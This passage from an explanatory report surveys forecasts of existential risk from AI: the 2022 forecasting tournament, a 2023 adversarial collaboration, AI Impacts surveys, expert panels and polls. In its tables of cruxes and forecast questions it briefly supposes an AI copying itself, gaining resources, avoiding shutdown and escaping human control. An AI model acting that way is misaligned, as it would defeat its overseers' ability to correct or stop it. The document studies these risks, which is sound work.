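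Participants began by forecasting alone and writing down their reasons. They then joined teams, which debated the forecasts and compiled a wiki with the best case for the team's median, the case for higher and lower figures, and the points still in dispute. Everyone could revise their numbers until 31 October. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and whom Scott Alexander quotes at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, counted 59 questions. (The institute's count of 172 presumably treats each deadline as a separate question.)

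Teams did not debate the chance that a pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity or cause extinction. The organisers worried that the discussion might produce dangerous ideas, so they asked for those probabilities only in surveys before and after the tournament, and nobody had to give reasons.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check in time

The institute can compare forecasts for 2024 or 2030 with what happens. For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger and colleagues had recommended for existential risk earlier that year. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The participants whose predictions were most accurate got the best scores, and the bonuses went to people who combined good scores with persuasive written arguments.

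The idea is that if the other participants are skilled and honest, guessing their answer requires working out what a careful person would conclude from the evidence, which is nearly the same task as estimating the risk. But participants are rewarded for their guess about other people, so someone who privately thought extinction 40 per cent likely could enter 40 per cent as their own forecast, predict that the superforecasters would say 1 per cent, and lose nothing. The method therefore gives people no reason to misreport their own view and little reason to improve it. If the whole panel shares a mistake, the participant who best predicts that mistake gets the highest score.

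People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. For extinction by AI before 2100, the median estimate was 0.088 per cent among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters, against 0.38 per cent among all superforecasters. Among AI experts, the median was 0.24 per cent for the top-scoring fifth, though that group consisted of five people, against 3 per cent for all the experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says these lower figures deserve extra weight if reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy in long-range forecasts. Some evidence shows that they do in short-range forecasts.

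She also gives a reason for doubt, which is that the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small social circle who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. Another problem is that people tend to assume others think as they do. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This error lowers their scores whether or not they are right about AI.

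### The forecasts of October 2022

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall below 5,000 people. These are the median probabilities by 2100:

| Hazard | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
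| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The totals come from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and most of the other figures come from Hadshar and Williams. The figures for nuclear war come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the experts' 0.09 per cent comes from the blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023).

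In the rows for AI, nuclear war and pathogens, the experts are specialists in that hazard, so the experts' answers come from different groups of people. The institute also asked for the totals separately. The superforecasters' estimates for the named hazards add up to an extinction risk of 0.47 per cent, less than half of their total. Medians need not add up, as in the 2008 Oxford survey, but the superforecasters may also have allowed for unlisted dangers.

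Measured in percentage points, most of the disagreement between the groups was about AI. They also disagreed about how soon the danger from AI would come. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI before 2050 at 0.03 per cent, a twelfth of their figure for 2100, while the AI experts put it at 1.1 per cent, more than a third of their figure for 2100.

The two groups' extinction estimates differ by the largest ratio for engineered pathogens, where the experts' figure is a hundred times the superforecasters'. Only seven of the 14 biological-risk experts answered the final survey, so their figure rests on very few people. It is also hard to reconcile with their other forecasts. The experts expected about as many deadly laboratory leaks as the superforecasters did, and their median forecast for biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, while the superforecasters'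 medians were 0.15 for attacks by states and 0.038 for attacks by others. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with the ways a disaster could start, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions did not cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

The groups were closer to each other on risks with a long historical record, but neither group simply adopted the historical rate. Several teams calculated from past epidemics a 20 to 24 per cent chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The superforecasters put the chance at 3.63 per cent and the experts at 8.14 per cent. Most participants justified going below the historical rate by citing vaccines, antibiotics and better public health. Alexander considers both estimates reasonable given the record, though the superforecasters'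 figure implies that modern conditions have cut the danger by more than four fifths.

Participants who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others. Knowledge of AI can hardly explain greater worry about nuclear war, so the participants probably differed in something more general, such as how fragile they think civilisation is. If so, one person's high estimates for three hazards are weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

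Recruitment probably widened the gap. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The institute warns that the experts don't represent their fields, so the table does not show what typical virologists or AI researchers believed in 2022. Still, the experts did not just repeat the movement's best-known numbers. The nuclear specialists' 0.55 per cent for extinction is more than five times Ord's figure for nuclear war, even though Ord also counted catastrophes with survivors.

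Ord and the superforecasters rank AI, nuclear war and natural hazards in the same order, but they disagree on the ratios between the risks as well as their size, contrary to what Hadshar writes. Ord rates AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters rate it five times as likely to cause extinction. Ord also puts engineered pathogens far above nuclear war, and the superforecasters put them below it. Both groups in the tournament gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the hazards, so they were closer in practice than their probabilities suggest. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers.

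### Why four months of argument changed so little

Hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants, partly for practical reasons. One person recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the details had faded. Teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", and their notes often looked hasty. Another participant kept wanting to set up calls to find the source of a disagreement. Commenters on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts, who were supposed to supply the specialist arguments, dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

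McCluskey thought the organisers had tried to cover too many topics, and would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who could not see how an AI could ever understand causes. After McCluskey recommended the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that person began to think the problem might be solvable.

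Alexander, who put the chance of extinction by AI at 33 per cent, argued that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months spent discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb it. The complaint was plausible, and the institute tested it the following year.

The two sides also had few ways to settle their disagreement by observation, because they made similar forecasts on many questions about the next few years. When both sides predict similar AI systems for 2030, neither can name an upcoming event that would prove the other wrong.

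Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, which is that participants may have looked for support for what they already thought. If they had weighed evidence as probability theory requires, months of hearing each other's best arguments should have moved them at least somewhat. Biased participants would be especially unlikely to change their minds "as the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". As evidence, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but ordinary ones for the near future, where events could soon prove them wrong. But someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people would make the same pattern of forecasts without being biased.

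### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The institute made a second, smaller and more intense attempt in April and May 2023, when it brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and argued their case well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

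The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Each participant had a call with someone from the other side every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned specialists in three sessions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

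| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because the public and governments had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release that March.

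Alexander's explanation therefore fails for at least these sceptics. They had spent 80 hours on the subject, and in a final survey each side could describe the other's main arguments much as the other side did. But the institute had picked sceptics who were already firm in their views and articulate, so the project can't show how far the same amount of study would have moved an ordinary superforecaster.

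The two groups also disagreed about how likely AI was to kill most of humanity, not just about whether a few people on remote islands would survive. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent.

### What each side said would change its mind

Together, the participants and organisers thought up about 250 possible "cruxes", events that would change people's estimates if they happened. They made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. In the table, the risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first if the event happens and then if it doesn't:

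| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that an AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Leading alignment researchers change their views | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
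| Superforecasters change their views | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Progress towards technology that could kill everyone | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't combine exactly.)

The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether testers would find an AI that could copy itself, but the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5 per cent on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. If testers found such an AI, the sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, but only to 1 per cent. If they did not, the concerned participants would be only slightly reassured.

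Some of this follows from arithmetic. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event. A consistent forecaster must have

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

Someone who puts U at 0.1 per cent can't give more than a 10 per cent chance to any event that would raise the figure to 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent risk already accounts for the whole 0.1 per cent. More generally, anyone with a very low estimate has to think that any event that would raise it much is unlikely. The institute adds that if one foreseeable event could settle the matter, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

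Rapid economic growth by 2030, a common subject in debates about AI, would not have changed the median participant's view in either group. Concerned participants cared most about whether researchers were learning to align AI, while sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technology or of an AI seeking power. Each group would also have learned a good deal from hearing that its own peers had changed their minds. That is sensible if the peers would do so only on strong evidence, but it could also leave everyone waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

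The answers were not very stable. On a question about a series of increasingly deadly AI accidents, the concerned group's estimate of the risk rose to 37 per cent when they spent about ten minutes on the forecast. In a longer exercise on a similar question, it fell to 17 per cent, perhaps because such accidents would also frighten governments into acting. If forecasters are inconsistent about whether an event raises or lowers the risk, the 5 per cent figure is only a rough measure of the share of the gap explained.

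### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass people at almost all economically important mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90 per cent and the concerned group at 88 per cent. But they disagreed about when AI would have as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

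The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly this could happen. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and leaves time to respond. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did.

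One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the concerned side relied on long arguments because predicting a break with the past takes more explaining than predicting that it will continue. Another thought this was probably right, but still took the sceptics' failure to change their minds as a strong sign that the case for high risk is weak. This reader reasoned that long arguments about the future are usually wrong and that the sceptics had good forecasting records. That point has some force, but several of the concerned participants also had good public records on short-run questions, and the sceptics had failed to persuade them.

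### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 questions. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, finds that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
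| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the first olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. Multiplying the ratios in the rows gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this assumes that the four results are independent. All four reflect much the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, and treated as a single result they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

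Climate technology progressed more slowly than either group forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts' greater accuracy may therefore partly reflect a general enthusiasm among experts for their own field.

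Across all 38 questions, the tournament's groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were less accurate than the median participant by 1.82 standard deviations. The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between accuracy and views on existential risk.

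Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from a separate survey. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well at predicting one year of AI progress. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but again the difference could be due to chance.

### Whether forecasting skill lasts until 2100

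Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about politics and economics that mostly resolved within two years. In one large comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 covers a period more than 130 times as long. The closest evidence on such long-range forecasts comes from a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasting and co-authored the tournament's report. On some types of question about world politics, experts forecasting 25 years ahead still beat simple extrapolation, but they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead.

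Nobody has good data on forecasting accuracy over longer periods. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review in which the researcher Luke Muehlhauser could not establish whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. Some habits of good forecasters, such as looking up base rates and distrusting vivid stories, should carry over, but expecting little change may not.

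A commenter on the tournament's announcement noticed that the group Samotsvety and the site Metaculus, which had both done very well in a forecasting contest that Alexander ran, put the risk from AI above the superforecasters' median. The sample is small, and the commenter, who also gave higher estimates, acknowledged that they may have noticed the pattern partly because of confirmation bias. Still, it shows that forecasters with good short-run records can give a wide range of estimates.

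Alexander thought the tournament had removed most of his usual reasons for disagreeing with experts, but he was unimpressed by the sceptics' arguments as McCluskey reported them. He lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction by AI from 33 per cent to between 20 and 25 per cent. The tournament revealed little about which group is right, so a partial concession like his is easier to defend than adopting either group's median.

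### After 2022

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT was released, so its figures reflect what people thought then. GPT-4 cost $63 million to train, according to a leaked estimate, already more than the $35 million that the median superforecaster had expected for the most expensive system by 2024. When the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, most kept their forecasts. But on Metaculus, the estimated chance of a catastrophe caused by AI had risen from 6 to 15 per cent within a year.

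The AI systems that the superforecasters underestimated may now forecast as well as they do. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several models from that of superforecasters on short-run questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison uses human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. Even if the models have caught up, their long-range forecasts suffer from the same lack of evidence as people's.

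A follow-up survey suggests how faster progress should affect the 2022 estimates. The institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or would transform the world to a similar degree. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The higher figures are therefore a better starting point for anyone who now considers such AI nearly certain by 2070, though the experts' figure is still six times the superforecasters'. Both may be too low if such AI arrives in the next few years instead of the 2060s.

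The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that human-level general AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. If he does say so, it would be strong evidence that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI, but it would leave open whether such an AI is likely to kill everyone.

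## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and recruits them far more widely than the 2022 tournament did. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them took part, a response rate of 15 per cent. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report their answers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person got one of three versions of the question at random:

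| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean for the version in the top row was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. That version has no deadline, so it also covers a catastrophe in 2300.

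The question covered both human extinction and futures in which people survive without power, but newspapers reported the result as a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader admits that nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent is for literal extinction. About 68 per cent of the researchers thought that AI better than people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly.

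### The later round

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The medians below are for the version without a deadline:

| Survey | Answers analysed | Response rate | Year with an even chance of AI better than people at every task | Median risk |
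|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

Opinion moved much less than the median, which doubled. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few change their minds. Across all three versions, the share who gave at least 10 per cent rose from about 47 to 51 per cent, and the mean for the version without a deadline rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Some of the rise may also come from who took part, since a smaller share of those invited answered in 2024.

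The disagreement within the field is much larger than the change between surveys. According to the commentator Hanania, a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything" and that outsiders therefore have no consensus to trust. The researchers do lack a consensus on the probability, but three quarters of them put the risk at 1 per cent or higher.

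These answers were 21 months old when they appeared. They probably also underrepresent people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to compile its list. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35 per cent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ too much to show a trend, and neither measures how likely researchers think a disaster is.

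### Whether worried researchers answer more often

Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited did not answer, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share y of the respondents hold some view, and that people who hold it are k times as likely to answer as people who don't. Among everyone invited, the share who hold the view is then

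x = y ÷ (y + k(1 − y))

In 2023, 47 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more when the question set no deadline. If researchers who held this view were three times as likely to respond as others, the true share among AI researchers would be 23 per cent. If everyone who did not respond thought the risk was zero, the share would still be 7 per cent (the response rate of 0.15 × 0.47).

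AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that k was close to 1. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and respondents could earn $50. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm, yet their median was also 5 per cent.

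This makes it hard to believe that a small group of campaigners produced the result, but the exact median is less certain. When asked how likely AI better than people at every task was to have "extremely bad" outcomes, 58 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 5 per cent. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest (0.58 ÷ 0.42), the true median would be below 5 per cent. Response rates can differ by that much, as women answered at about two thirds of the average rate. The bias could also have lowered the median, because people who had studied in Asia answered less often than average and gave higher risks. A different team asked a similar question in 2019, and Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was 2 per cent, from 524 of the 2,652 researchers invited.

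### What researchers name as their greatest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take an unpaid survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses (4.3 per cent of those invited). Their open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

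Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. Deliberate misuse by criminals and others was the most common answer (10.6 per cent), followed by careless or inappropriate use (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and job losses (7.1). 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

The answers to the open question suggest that many of the probabilities are quick guesses that respondents do not hold very strongly. Someone who firmly believed that AI had a 10 per cent chance of permanently ending human control would probably name that as their main worry, although a researcher can consistently give extinction a 5 per cent chance and worry most about misinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts found the same order of concerns in 2023, when 86 per cent of its respondents thought that false information deserved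 substantial or extreme concern, more than for any of the ten other scenarios. Only a tenth of its respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of superhuman machines.

Concern about existential risk also varies with whether researchers expect artificial general intelligence. Among those who told O'Donovan and colleagues that it was inevitable, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed.

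### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now puts new questions every month to the same group of people. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts, whom they chose from industry, academia and policy. The panel's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years:

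| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30 per cent in the slow one.

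Each figure applies only if its scenario comes true, so readers who want an overall estimate have to weight the figures by how likely they think each scenario is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25 per cent chance, and treats slow progress as the only alternative, would put the risk from AI by 2100 at 4 per cent (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2).

The 2022 tournament used the same definition of catastrophe. Its superforecasters put the risk from AI at 2.13 per cent and its AI experts put it at 12 per cent, which almost match the new panel's figures for slow and rapid progress. The institute's later work found that the two groups disagreed about much more than the speed of progress, though different assumptions about speed could alone produce a gap of about this size. Even when told to assume very fast progress, the new experts gave a slightly lower figure than the tournament's experts had four years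 earlier. Recruitment is a likely reason, since many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked superforecasters and members of the public about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70 per cent chance, the median expert 62 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Superforecasters evidently consider AI dangerous, but in 2022 they doubted that its accidents and misuse would escalate enough to kill a tenth of humanity or everyone.

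### The general public

Public polls about the end of humanity give much more alarming results. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Even more, 63 per cent, thought people were likely to lose control of AI. In a September 2026 poll, taken after several people in the industry had given public warnings, about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

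YouGov weighted its sample to match the adult population, so self-selection is a much smaller problem here than in surveys of specialists. But it is unclear what respondents meant by "somewhat likely". If most people thought that AI would more probably than not destroy humanity by 2050, the public's median estimate of the chance of an event with 50 deaths could hardly be as low as 35 per cent. Either they expect the end to come later, or many of them use "somewhat likely" for a chance well below one half. The polls show that the fear is common, but they don't provide a public estimate that can be compared with the researchers' 10 per cent.

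### A much lower threshold for catastrophe

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe a three-round, anonymous Delphi study they ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in late 2025. It asked about catastrophe, which need not mean extinction. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in academia, industry, government and civil society. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

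A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy across a civilisation. A million deaths is about 0.012 per cent of humanity, and the institute's panel considered a toll some 800 times larger. Hurricane Katrina would have passed the financial threshold. An event could exceed either of these thresholds several times over without threatening humanity's survival.

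Readers can't combine the 24 probabilities into a total either. If the risks were independent, 18 of them at 10 per cent and six at 5 per cent would give

1 − (0.90^18 × 0.95^6) = 89 per cent

for at least one catastrophe by 2030. The institute's experts gave only 62 per cent for a disaster with far fewer deaths and twenty more years in which to happen. Part of the explanation is that the categories overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The MIT figures are also means, not medians, and they include damage to institutions. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and they are more useful for ranking the risks than for judging their size.

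The paper's introduction attributes a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI to "forecasters" in the 2022 tournament, but that figure was the median for the AI experts. The superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent.

### The safety leaders

The people who work on these dangers full time give the highest figures of any professional group. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. The middle half ranged from 14 to 50 per cent, and nine people gave 70 per cent or more.

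Not all respondents had the same outcome in mind. One put extinction below 10 per cent but thought disempowerment was much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as an existential catastrophe if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Respondents who gave earlier dates for when AI will be able to do nearly all jobs also gave somewhat higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so these forecasts accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation.

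Critics of the survey objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a set of ideas, had recommended essays arguing for some of those ideas, and had then published the guests' answers as the views of the field's leaders. The organisers replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays, and that many would have already thought about the questions. Even so, the guest list favoured people with certain views. People who think powerful AI is a century away seldom work on preventing it from causing human extinction, and people who worry mainly about bias or surveillance tend to call themselves AI ethicists and attend other meetings.

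AI Impacts' data show how strong such a filter could be. In its 2024 survey, 51 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. About half of those who gave at least 10 per cent therefore gave at least 25 per cent, which is the safety leaders' median. Selecting only researchers who gave at least 10 per cent would produce about the same median, without any of them learning anything new.

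### The audience at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares gave a public talk at Harvard on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then presented him with counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 who attended, who completed a questionnaire both before and after the event. Kestin and Soares used AI Impacts' question without a deadline but told respondents to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded.

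Before Soares spoke, the median answer was already in the 40 to 60 per cent range, about ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023. The added assumption probably raised the answers, and AI had advanced a great deal since then. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed with the same sentence.

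Newcomers and self-described experts arrived with similarly high estimates, so familiarity with the arguments does not explain why the audience was so worried.

After an hour of talk and questions, the median estimate rose to the 60 to 80 per cent range. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People who already know the arguments have less to learn from an introduction, so one would expect this pattern whether or not the arguments are sound. Some of the audience may also have given higher answers out of politeness to a speaker who wanted to persuade them.

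### Knowledge or self-selection

The case that specialists know something others don't begins with the fact that selection is compatible with being right. If the arguments for danger are good, people who understand them will become worried, and some will then change career. A field full of worried people is what one would see in either case. Among AI Impacts' respondents, those who had thought a lot about the social effects of superhuman machines gave similar or somewhat higher risks than those who had not. (Worry may also be what made them think about it.)

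Other AI researchers are not a neutral standard either. Kestin and Soares point out that people who build AI may have chosen the work because they expect it to go well. A researcher who came to think that AI would kill everyone might resign and stop publishing, and AI Impacts would then no longer survey them. The 10 per cent median could therefore be too low as easily as too high.

Informed sceptics exist but are missing from the safety leaders' sample. After a median of 80 hours on the subject, the sceptics in the institute's 2023 collaboration still put the risk at 0.12 per cent. None of the 59 leaders gave less than 5 per cent. If a quarter of the people qualified to attend had thought the risk was 1 per cent or lower, as a quarter of AI researchers do, a random sample of 59 would have had about a 1 in 20 million chance of including none of them. Knowledge of the subject could explain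 some of the difference, but to explain all of it, practically everyone who acquired that knowledge would have to be convinced, and the sceptics in the collaboration were not.

Self-selection therefore probably explains much of the gap between 10 and 25 per cent. It does not follow that the lower figure is more accurate, because people with higher estimates would self-select in the same way even if they were right.

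Several kinds of data could separate the two explanations. Researchers could ask students for their estimates before they choose a speciality, and ask again five years later. If future safety specialists gave high figures at the start, selection would be the main cause. If their figures rose only after they had studied the subject, learning or the influence of new colleagues would be a better explanation. Researchers could remove some of that doubt with an experiment in which they paid a random half of a group of AI researchers to spend a few weeks studying the best arguments from both sides. The Harvard event had no comparison group, and its audience had volunteered. Researchers could also interview people who had left AI safety, or had looked into it and decided against it, because a survey of leaders cannot reach these sceptics.

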